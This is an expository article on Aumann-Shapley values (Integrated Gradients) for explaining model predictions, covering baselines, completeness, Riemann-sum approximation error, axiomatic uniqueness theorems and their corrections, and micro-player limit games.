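# Aumann-Shapley values for feature attribution and their computation by Riemann sums

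## Dividing a change in output among the inputs

The Aumann-Shapley value is a rule for dividing a change in a function's output among the inputs whose changes produced it. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Economists adopted the rule for cost sharing, where the function gives a project's cost, the inputs are the participants' demands, and each participant's value is their share of the bill. In machine learning, the same formula is called Integrated Gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed it to explain single predictions of neural networks, and applied it to networks that recognise objects, grade eye disease, translate sentences and screen molecules.

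For most networks, the integral in the formula is impossible to compute exactly, so programs approximate it with a finite sum. The resulting attributions have an error whose size depends on the number of terms in the sum and the smoothness of the network.

### Models, baselines and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns one number $f(x)$. The features may be the brightnesses of the pixels in a photograph, or a loan applicant's income, age and debts. If the model is a classifier that returns a score for each of many classes, $f$ is the score of one class.

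An attribution gives each feature a number, its share of a change in the output. That change is measured from the output at a baseline, a reference input $x'$. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares this to a car's speed, which has meaning only relative to something else, usually the road. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the usual baselines as all features at zero, the population average, a case from the training data, or an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

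Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to pick a baseline whose output is close to zero. The change in output is then nearly the whole output, and the user can mostly ignore the baseline. Cui and Fan reject this advice. An object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a completely black image, and finding an input that brings the box coordinates to zero is nearly impossible. They would choose the baseline by looking at the input alone, and explain the difference between the two outputs whatever the baseline's output is. This seems right, and the formula already allows it, because it divides $f(x) - f(x')$ rather than $f(x)$.

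The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives. A model is differentiable at a point if the gradient there predicts the effect of any small change in the input, with an error that shrinks to zero faster than the change itself. Few modern networks are differentiable everywhere, because their most common building block, the ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$.

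### Why the slope at the input is not enough

The division is easy for a linear model, because each input's share is its coefficient times its change. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1$ moves from 0 to 2, then $x_1$ adds 6 to the output. In a nonlinear model, the partial derivatives take the place of the coefficients, so the obvious first try is to multiply each partial derivative at the input by the change in its feature.

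Multiplying a feature's change by the slope at the input can give the wrong attribution even in a model with one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. Since $x$ is the only feature, its attribution should be the full increase of 1. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the method gives an attribution of $2 \times 0 = 0$.

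Real classifiers can have the same problem. One that already gives its answer a probability of 0.999 is on a similar plateau, so its gradient is small for every feature, including those that produced the high probability. The gradient at the input measures the effect of a further small change, whereas an attribution concerns a change that has already happened. Using the slope at the baseline instead does not help. In the example, that slope is 1 and the product is 2, which is twice the actual change in output.

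It helps to look at the slopes between the endpoints. As the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the output's change of 1.

### The formula and completeness

The Aumann-Shapley value extends this averaging to many features. All of them move together from baseline to input along the straight-line path $x' + t(x - x')$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At $t = 0.3$ each feature has covered 30% of its own change. The attribution of feature $i$ is

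$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

The integral is the average of the partial derivative over the path, and the factor in front is the feature's total change. As $t$ increases by a tiny amount $dt$, feature $i$ changes by $(x_i - x'_i)\,dt$, which changes the output by that amount times the partial derivative at the current point. The formula adds up these contributions along the path. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input therefore has an attribution of zero. For example, if the baseline is black, a black pixel always has zero attribution, even if the network relies on its being black.

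The attributions add up to the change in output, a property that goes by the name of completeness. The proof takes three lines:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)\,dt$$

$$= \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\, f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

$$= f(x) - f(x').$$

The first line moves the sum inside the integral. The second uses the chain rule. When all features move at once, the output's rate of change is the sum of each partial derivative times the speed of its feature. The third line uses the fundamental theorem of calculus.

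The proof holds for a model with continuous partial derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues use a weaker condition, that $f$ is continuous and the points where its partial derivatives jump have no volume in the space of inputs. They note that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operations meet this condition. In the plateau example, the path crosses the corner only at $t = 1/2$, and a single point does not affect an integral. But a straight line has no volume either, so the condition still allows a path to lie entirely within the set of problem points. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the crease where the partial derivatives do not exist, so the formula's integrand is undefined.

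Both the path and the derivatives have to make sense. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on banks' stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, notes that some changes have no halfway point, such as a new version of the model code or a discretionary adjustment by a committee.

### A worked example

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output goes from 0 to 1. On the path both features equal $t$, so the partial derivatives are

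$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2^2 = t^2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 2x_1x_2 = 2t^2 .$$

The integrand for each feature is its derivative, as a function of $t$, multiplied by the feature's total change. Both features change by 1, so the integrands equal the derivatives. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $\phi_1 = 1/3$ and $\phi_2 = 2/3$, which add up to 1 as they must. The second attribution is twice the first because $x_2$ is squared, so at every point of the path a small step in $x_2$ changes the output twice as much as the same step in $x_1$.

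The gradient at the input would give the two features 1 and 2, which sum to three times the change in output. At the baseline, the gradient is zero for both features.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) adds a separate term $x_3$ to the same function and obtains the same shares for the product. It compares these shares with the random-order Shapley value, which gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 1/2 each. To compute that value, one switches the two features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. The product stays at 0 until both features have been switched, so the whole increase of 1 is credited to whichever is switched second.

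### From the integral to a sum

A computer cannot evaluate the partial derivative at every point of the path, so it picks $m$ of them. The sum in Sundararajan and colleagues is

$$\hat\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

This is a Riemann sum. It divides the path into $m$ equal intervals, where $m$ is the grid resolution, and treats the derivative as constant on each interval, equal to its value at the right end. Each grid point requires one gradient evaluation, a forward and backward pass through the network that gives the partial derivatives for all features at once. The sum therefore takes about $m$ gradient evaluations, regardless of the number of features.

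With $m = 5$, the Riemann sum in the worked example is the average of the squares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which is 2.2/5 = 0.44. The computed shares are 0.44 for $x_1$ and 0.88 for $x_2$, while the exact shares are about 0.333 and 0.667. The difference between the finite sum and the exact integral is the quadrature error, here about 0.107 for $x_1$ and 0.213 for $x_2$.

| Grid resolution $m$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total | Excess over the true change of 1 |
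|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.880 | 1.320 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.770 | 1.155 | 0.155 |
| 50 | 0.343 | 0.687 | 1.030 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.335 | 0.670 | 1.005 | 0.005 |

The row for $m = 1$ is the gradient at the input again. Cui and Fan note that, in general, the popular product of gradient and input is an Integrated Gradients sum with one step and a baseline of zero, which makes it a crude version of the same approximation.

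Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the Riemann sum within 5% of the integral, though their translation network took 100 to 1,000. Even for the product $x_1x_2^2$, the sum needs 31 steps to get that close. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces its points unevenly and gives them unequal weights, integrates the $t^2$ in this example exactly with two evaluations.

In practice, the exact shares are unknown, so the quadrature error of a single feature cannot be measured. The error in the total can be, because completeness requires the exact shares to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. The completeness gap, listed in the last column of the table, is the absolute difference between the sum of the computed attributions and $f(x) - f(x')$. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it the completeness error in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution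 Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, gives the difference as a percentage of the change in output. The *Integrated Gradients* reference page for Captum, a software library that works with PyTorch models, uses the term "convergence delta". By default, Captum uses 50 Gauss-Legendre points and a baseline of zero, and it returns the delta only on request.

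Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap equals the absolute quadrature error of the summed integrand, and on that basis they use the gap to measure numerical accuracy. A large gap always means that something is wrong with the sum, but the gap can also be small when the individual attributions are inaccurate, because errors in different features can cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ on the same path, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. The sum with $m = 5$ gives 1.2 and −1.2, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are off by a fifth.

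Errors in the shares can also partly cancel in ordinary software output. A sample run in the guide version of Captum's *Integrated Gradients* applies 100 steps to $\max(0, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2))$ at the input $(5, 2)$. The function is zero for the first third of the path and then rises linearly, so the exact shares are 10/3 and −4/3. The program prints 3.3428 and −1.3371, with a delta of 0.0057. The error in the first share is about 0.0095, well above the delta. This discrepancy is small, but it shows that the delta is not an upper bound on the error in a share.

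### Three questions

How much we can trust the printed numbers depends on three questions, which have to be answered separately.

Completeness alone does not single out this integral, because the split into 1/3 and 2/3 and the equal split both add up to 1. Belahcen and Mussard's description of the equal split as biased presupposes the integral as the standard. The case for the integral has to come from axioms, the conditions that any fair division should meet. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) offer several sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, while *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) derives the formula for any fixed smooth path and leaves the choice of path open. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. If so, the most one can ask is that the assumptions be explicit and reasonable.

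In the table, using ten times as many points cut the gap between the sum and the integral to about a tenth. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound of the same kind for any model whose gradient does not change too abruptly along the path. It is not obvious that networks with corners meet this condition.

Greater accuracy requires more gradient evaluations, which take time and money. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model, used 73,216 of them for a single final calculation over 128 baselines, with 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for five. For an image model, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) treats the error as negligible at 64 steps because the top-ranked contributions were nearly the same as at 512. The accuracy needed probably depends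 on the use. Someone who looks at a heatmap to see which region of a photograph mattered most needs only the ranking, which the worked example gets right with a single grid point. An insurer who tells a customer how much of the premium is due to each item in the credit file needs the amounts, and at $m = 1$ the amounts in the example add up to three times the total to be divided.

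## The axiomatic case for the straight-line integral

An axiomatic case for a rule of division is a proof that only that rule satisfies a given list of axioms. The Aumann-Shapley value has several such proofs. Machine-learning researchers borrowed theirs from cost sharing, and extending them to neural networks was harder than it first appeared.

### From Shapley's value to a continuum of players

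In 1953 Shapley studied games in which every group $S$ of the $n$ players can earn a known amount $v(S)$ by cooperating. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

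Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the size of the group $S$. The fraction is the proportion of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides exactly $v(N)$ among the players, treats interchangeable players alike, gives zero to players who never add anything, and gives each player the sum of their two values when two games are added together.

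*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of turning a model into such a game. The relevant one treats the features as players and defines $v(S)$ as the change in output when only the features in $S$ move from baseline to input. This game's Shapley value is the random-order Shapley value.

Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book is about games with so many players that no single one matters, such as the voters of a large country. In the idealised version, the players form a continuum, like the points of a line. For example, if a plant makes $x_1$ tonnes of one product and $x_2$ tonnes of another at a total cost of $f(x_1, x_2)$, each infinitesimal bit of output is a player, and the cost of a coalition is $f$ evaluated at the amounts of the two products it contains.

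We can't average over $n!$ orders when $n$ is infinite, but large finite groups show what to expect. Suppose 10 players of each of two types arrive in random order. When half of all the players have arrived, the number of the first type among them averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With 10,000 players of each type, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is only about 35. So when there are many players and a fraction $t$ of them has arrived, those who have arrived include very nearly a fraction $t$ of each type.

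The next speck of product $i$ then joins a crowd at about the point $tx$, and it adds the partial derivative there times its own size. The specks of each product arrive evenly over time, so together they add

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,dt .$$

This is the diagonal formula, named after the diagonal of the box between $0$ and $x$. Replacing $0$ with a general baseline gives the formula for Integrated Gradients.

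Sun and Sundararajan (2011) describe the same effect with random walks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. The random-order Shapley value averages over walks along the edges of the box from baseline to input. If the walks instead follow the lines of a fine grid in the box, most of them stay close to the diagonal, and for a regular enough function their average attribution tends to the integral. They state this in a remark, without proof. Limit theorems for micro-player games, in which every small step of a feature is a player, give the exact conditions.

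### The axioms of cost sharing

In cost sharing, the baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing. Higher demand never lowers the cost, and no participant's share is negative. Sun and Sundararajan summarise the main theorems, which use the axioms in the table below. In the table, $A_i(f)$ is a method's attribution to feature $i$ for the model $f$, written $A_i(f; x', x)$ in axioms that compare different baselines or inputs. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it.

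| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in output. | $\sum_i A_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Additivity | The attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions. | $A_i(f+g) = A_i(f) + A_i(g)$ |
| Linearity | The same holds for weighted sums. | $A_i(af+bg) = aA_i(f) + bA_i(g)$ |
| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero. | If $\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(f) = 0$ |
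| Affine scale invariance | A feature's unit and zero point do not matter. | $A_i(f; x', x) = A_i(f\circ T^{-1}; Tx', Tx)$, where $T$ turns one feature $x_j$ into $cx_j + d$ with $c \neq 0$ |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal baselines and equal inputs get equal attributions. | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$, $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(f) = A_j(f)$ |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving towards the input never lowers the output, no attribution is negative. | If $f$ never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$, then $A_i(f) \ge 0$ |
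| Demand monotonicity | If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not reduce its attribution. | If $\partial f/\partial x_i \ge 0$ everywhere, and $y$ equals $x$ except that $y_i > x_i$, then $A_i(f; x', y) \ge A_i(f; x', x)$ |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to feature values. | If $f(x) = G(\sum_j x_j)$ and $x' = 0$, then $A_i(f) = c\,x_i$ for some number $c$ |

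Scale invariance matters because units are conventions. Temperature's share of the attribution for a forecast should not grow when someone converts the data from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Linearity matters for a model that averages several others, because its attributions should be the same average of theirs.

In 1982 Billera and Heath, and also Mirman and Tauman, proved that the Aumann-Shapley value is the only cost-sharing rule that satisfies the additivity, dummy, scale invariance and proportionality axioms. In 1999 Friedman and Moulin replaced proportionality with demand monotonicity. The only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms, along with equal treatment of the participants and a continuity condition near zero demand, is the random-order Shapley value.

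Friedman showed in 2004 what remains with neither proportionality nor monotonicity. Given completeness, additivity and dummy leave exactly the path methods. A path method moves from baseline to input along some monotone path $\gamma$ and gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$A_i^\gamma(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt ,$$

or it averages such attributions over several paths. The Aumann-Shapley value uses the straight line. The random-order Shapley value uses $n!$ paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. So the basic axioms leave the path open.

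### When the path makes no difference

For some models every path leads to the same attributions. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, show when this happens with Stokes' theorem, which converts the difference between two path integrals into an integral over the surface between them. With two features, take two paths of which one runs above the other, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. At each value of $x_1$ the upper path has a larger $x_2$, so the slope in $x_1$ differs between the paths by whatever the mixed derivative adds up to on the way from one to the other. Hence

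$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 ,$$

taken over the region between the paths.

If $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, its mixed partial derivatives are zero and every path gives feature $i$ the change in its own term. Ward and colleagues show that this also holds for terms with jumps, because the linearity and dummy axioms are enough to determine the attributions.

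For the product $x_1x_2$, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The path that changes $x_2$ first runs above the straight line, and the path that changes $x_1$ first runs below it. Each path encloses a triangle of the same area with the line, so their attributions deviate from the straight-line integral by equal and opposite amounts. The random-order Shapley value averages the two paths and therefore equals the integral. Ward and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any number of features if the model consists of single-feature terms and products of two features.

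Sun and Sundararajan's result is more general, covering any multilinear function plus single-feature terms, so it allows products of any number of different features. One of their examples is a firm's spending on an imported good, which is the product of quantity, price and exchange rate. If the quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Both methods attribute about 8.6 of this to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Sun and Sundararajan also prove the converse, that if the two methods agree for every baseline and input, the function must have this form.

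Guillermo Owen had found the connection from the other side in 1972. He turned any finite game into a multilinear function by letting each player $i$ join independently with probability $q_i$ and taking the expected earnings,

$$f(q) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i\in S} q_i \prod_{i\notin S} (1-q_i).$$

The Aumann-Shapley value of this function, from all $q_i = 0$ to all $q_i = 1$, is the Shapley value of the game. To see why, let every player arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. When player $i$ arrives at time $t$, the players already present are exactly the group $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$. Integrating this over $t$ gives $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, the weight in Shapley's formula.

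The function $x_1x_2^2$ is not multilinear because $x_2$ is squared. Its mixed derivative, $2x_2$, integrates to 2/3 over the triangle above the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and to 1/3 over the triangle below. The straight line gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1/3, so the upper path gives it $1/3 + 2/3 = 1$ and the lower path gives it $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$. The average over these two paths is 1/2, which differs from the straight-line value.

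### The axiom that separates the two values

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the axioms for the random-order Shapley value and the straight-line integral. Both methods satisfy dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and symmetry. The random-order Shapley value also satisfies demand monotonicity, while the integral also satisfies proportionality.

Proportionality is what decides the case of $x_1x_2^2$, although the function does not depend on a sum. It can be written as a combination of functions that do:

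$$x_1x_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[(x_1+2x_2)^3 - 2(x_1+x_2)^3 + x_1^3 - 6x_2^3\big].$$

At the input $(1,1)$, with baseline zero, the first cube is 27. Measuring $x_2$ in half-units turns $x_1 + 2x_2$ into a plain sum with the values 1 and 2, so by scale invariance and proportionality the 27 divides into 9 and 18. The cube of $x_1 + x_2$ is 8, which divides into 4 and 4. Each of the last two terms depends on a single feature and is attributed entirely to it. By linearity, $x_1$ gets $(9 - 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3$ and $x_2$ gets $(18 - 8 - 6)/6 = 2/3$. The random-order Shapley value treats the other terms identically but divides the 27 into 10 and 17, which produces the equal split.

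The best argument for the integral is that units of the same good should have the same price. Suppose two firms order 1 and 3 units of a good, and the total cost is the cube of the total quantity, or 64. Under the integral, both firms pay 16 a unit. Under the random-order Shapley value, the smaller firm pays 19 a unit and the larger pays 15. If the larger firm split its order among three accounts of one unit each, its bill would rise from 45 to 48. A model's explanation has the same defect if it depends on whether a quantity enters the data as one column or several.

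The random-order Shapley value, by contrast, does not depend on the scale used to measure a feature, even if the conversion between scales is nonlinear. Ward and colleagues count this as an advantage of the random-order approach. As *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes, the random-order value depends only on the points where each feature is at either its baseline or its input value. Relabelling the points in between therefore has no effect on it, but can change the straight-line integral. Consider a box with a square base, whose volume is its height $x_1$ times the square of the side $x_2$. As both go from 0 to 1, the integral gives 1/3 to the height and 2/3 to the base. If the data record the area of the base instead of its side, the integral gives 1/2 to each, although the boxes and their volumes are the same. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this,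 because squaring is not an affine change.

The integral also violates demand monotonicity. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ be the number of complete jars that a factory can assemble from $x_1$ lids and $x_2$ glasses. With 9 lids and 10 glasses, the integral attributes all 9 jars to the lids, because one more glass would not help at any point of the path. With 11 lids and 10 glasses, it attributes all 10 jars to the glasses. The two extra lids reduce the lids' attribution from 9 to 0, whereas under the random-order Shapley value they raise it from 4.5 to 5. Smoothing the corner does not remove the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that as smooth approximations to each ReLU become closer, the integral converges to its value for the original network, provided that no segment of the path lies where the network is not differentiable. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the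 input $(1,3)$, where the integral attributes everything to $x_1$, and consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either this answer or the Shapley value's.

They also object to the random-order Shapley value on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so there are far too many orders to evaluate, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The corners also mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline, and the network may behave erratically on such strange inputs.

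Neither side has a decisive argument. Proportionality seems persuasive when the features share a natural unit, as pixels or sums of money do. In a table that mixes age, income and blood pressure, the sum of the columns means little and the choice between income and its logarithm is a matter of taste, so independence of the measuring scale seems more important. Friedman and Moulin also thought proportionality unnatural because it applies to only a small fraction of cases, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

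### The uniqueness claim of 2017 and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment to judge attributions by. When a test gave an odd result, the cause could be the attribution method, the network, or the unnatural images used in the test. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy linearity, dummy, completeness and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions), and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the random-order Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms.

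They cited Friedman's theorem for the claim about path methods, reasoning that cost sharing is attribution with a baseline of zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, checked whether the theorem's assumptions hold for neural networks. The theorem covers only continuously differentiable costs that never fall as demand rises, and only cost-sharing rules whose shares are never negative. But ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the claim is false if it is restricted to monotone paths, as Friedman's theorem is.

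A method can satisfy all four axioms without being an average over monotone paths. One such method uses a path that goes once around the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. For $f = x_1x_2$, adding up the changes along this path gives $x_1$ an attribution of −1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 2. No average over monotone paths can give a negative attribution here, because $f$ never decreases on the square when either feature increases. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies these axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

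They repair this by adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. For a fixed baseline and continuously differentiable models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof rescales the region between baseline and input to turn attribution into a cost-sharing problem, then adds a linear function to the model that is steep enough to make their sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and linearity allows them to subtract the contribution of the added function. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max operations as long as almost all of the paths meet the points where the model is not differentiable only in isolated places. The same axiom repairs the uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients in Sundararajan and Najmi, which had the same gap.

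The symmetry claim was wrong as well. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that the axiom applies only to features with equal baselines and equal inputs. Such features must move together, but the path need not be straight for the others. Their counterexample adds a bend to the straight line that vanishes when the two features' endpoints match. They describe this path as monotone, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ its first coordinate initially decreases. The objection still holds, because serial cost sharing, an older rule, provides a monotone counterexample. Under this rule, all demands grow from zero at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its final value. For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,3)$, this path gives the features 1/2 and 5/2, while the straight line gives 3/2 each.

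Serial cost sharing fails scale invariance. If one measures $x_2$ in units three times as large, both features end at 1, the path becomes straight and the attributions change to 3/2 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accordingly add scale invariance to symmetry, which is enough to single out the straight line among monotone paths. This is one of their four characterisations:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only the integral | Models covered |
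|---|---|---|
| Those using a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| All | Completeness, linearity, positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| All | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions; ReLU networks if positivity is added |
| All | Division of products by exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | Analytic functions |

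A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. The results for ReLU networks hold only where the integral exists, so they exclude straight lines that run along a crease.

The characterisation by symmetry depends on allowing only methods that use a single path. The random-order Shapley value also satisfies both axioms and is excluded only because it averages over many paths. Using a single path takes less computation, but that does not justify the restriction on grounds of fairness.

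Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ is nowhere larger than the slope of $g$ in feature $j$, then feature $i$ gets no more in $f$, per unit of its change, than feature $j$ gets in $g$. A function of the features' sum has the same slope in every feature, so all features must get the same amount per unit. This is a more general form of proportionality, so anyone who rejects proportionality must also reject symmetric monotonicity.

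The rule of division by exponents attributes 1/3 of $x_1x_2^2$ to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. This characterisation extends the rule to other functions by requiring a function's attributions to be the limit of those of its Taylor polynomials around the baseline. These polynomials do not converge on the whole region for every analytic function, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume they do. For example, the series of the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ around 0 converges only for $z$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The characterisation therefore needs to be restricted to functions whose series converges all the way from the baseline to the input. The other three characterisations do not rely on this convergence.

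Lerma and Lucas observe that the 2017 proof of completeness relies on assumptions that are too weak even for one feature. It requires only that the function be continuous and have partial derivatives almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions. It rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded and which are differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the steepness condition.

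### What an axiomatic proof can establish

A uniqueness theorem shows what users give up by choosing another method. Someone who insists on an equal split of $x_1x_2^2$ can keep linearity, completeness, positivity and scale invariance, but not proportionality. The theorem makes disagreements more precise but cannot settle them, because it does not justify the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and note that in cost sharing no rule has every desirable property.

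The theorems also assume that the axioms hold for every model in a large class, while a user usually has one model to explain. Sun and Sundararajan stress that several methods may satisfy the same axioms on that model. For example, when costs rise at an increasing rate, the integral satisfies demand monotonicity too, so a user with such a model cannot use that axiom to rule out the integral.

The axioms assume a given baseline and do not involve the data. Ward and colleagues consider the uniqueness claims irrelevant to most applications and prefer to ask which change from baseline to input makes sense. A sports team cannot add half a player, so switching features one at a time suits a team, whereas an income can rise gradually. When this question has an answer, it seems a better basis for choosing a method than the axioms. When it has none, they recommend the straight line because it usually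 stays closer to the training data.

The theorems concern the exact integral, but programs compute a Riemann sum. At any grid resolution where the gradients exist, the sum still satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance, positivity and proportionality. This includes the sum with $m = 1$, which is the product of the gradient and the change in the feature. Completeness is the only axiom of the proportionality theorem that the numerical approximation can break.

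## Limit theorems that lead from finite games to the integral

The micro-player game is a cooperative game whose players are small steps in each feature's change. Each feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. These attributions satisfy completeness at every grid resolution, while those from a Riemann sum may not. As the steps shrink, the game's attributions converge to the Aumann-Shapley value if the model is smooth enough.

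Economists already had such a game for goods that come in whole units. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) studies a rule under which every requested unit is a player and each agent pays the sum of the prices of their units. When the two firms order 1 and 3 units at a total cost of 64, the game has four identical players, so every unit costs 16, as under the integral. If we instead divide each firm's order into $m$ equal steps, whatever its size, the smaller firm pays $16 + 3/m$. This equals the random-order Shapley value of 19 when $m = 1$ and approaches 16 as $m$ grows.

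### The game on the box between two inputs

Belahcen and Mussard use steps of this kind to explain why a model's output differs between two inputs. Suppose that $k$ features change, and let $t_i$ run from 0 to 1 as feature $i$ moves from its baseline value to its input value. The points $t = (t_1, \ldots, t_k)$ fill the unit cube, and the straight-line path from baseline to input is its diagonal. Let $g(t)$ be the model's output at $t$.

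They first separate the interaction between the features from the effects that smaller groups have without the others. For two features, the interaction at position $t$ is

$$r(t_1,t_2) = g(t_1,t_2) - g(t_1,0) - g(0,t_2) + g(0,0).$$

For $k$ features, the corresponding sum runs over all subsets $T$ of the features, with sign $(-1)^{k-|T|}$ and the sliders outside $T$ set to zero. Belahcen and Mussard call $r$ the residual interaction surface. It is zero when any of the features is at its baseline, and its value when all of them reach their final values is the total interaction to be divided among them. In their test function $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, the surface for the first two features is $t_1t_2^2$. The third feature has no interactions, so its whole effect is attributed to it.

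Each of the $k$ sliders now moves in $m$ steps of length $1/m$, and each step is a player. The worth of a group of players is the value of $r$ at the position their steps add up to. It depends only on how many steps of each feature the group contains. The Shapley values of all $km$ players add up to the value of $r$ when every slider is at 1, so completeness holds by construction.

At $m = 1$, the interaction contributes nothing until all features have moved, so the features share it equally. Adding each feature's separate effect to its share gives the random-order Shapley value. As $m$ grows, the value of the micro-player game moves from this Shapley value to the Aumann-Shapley value in the limit.

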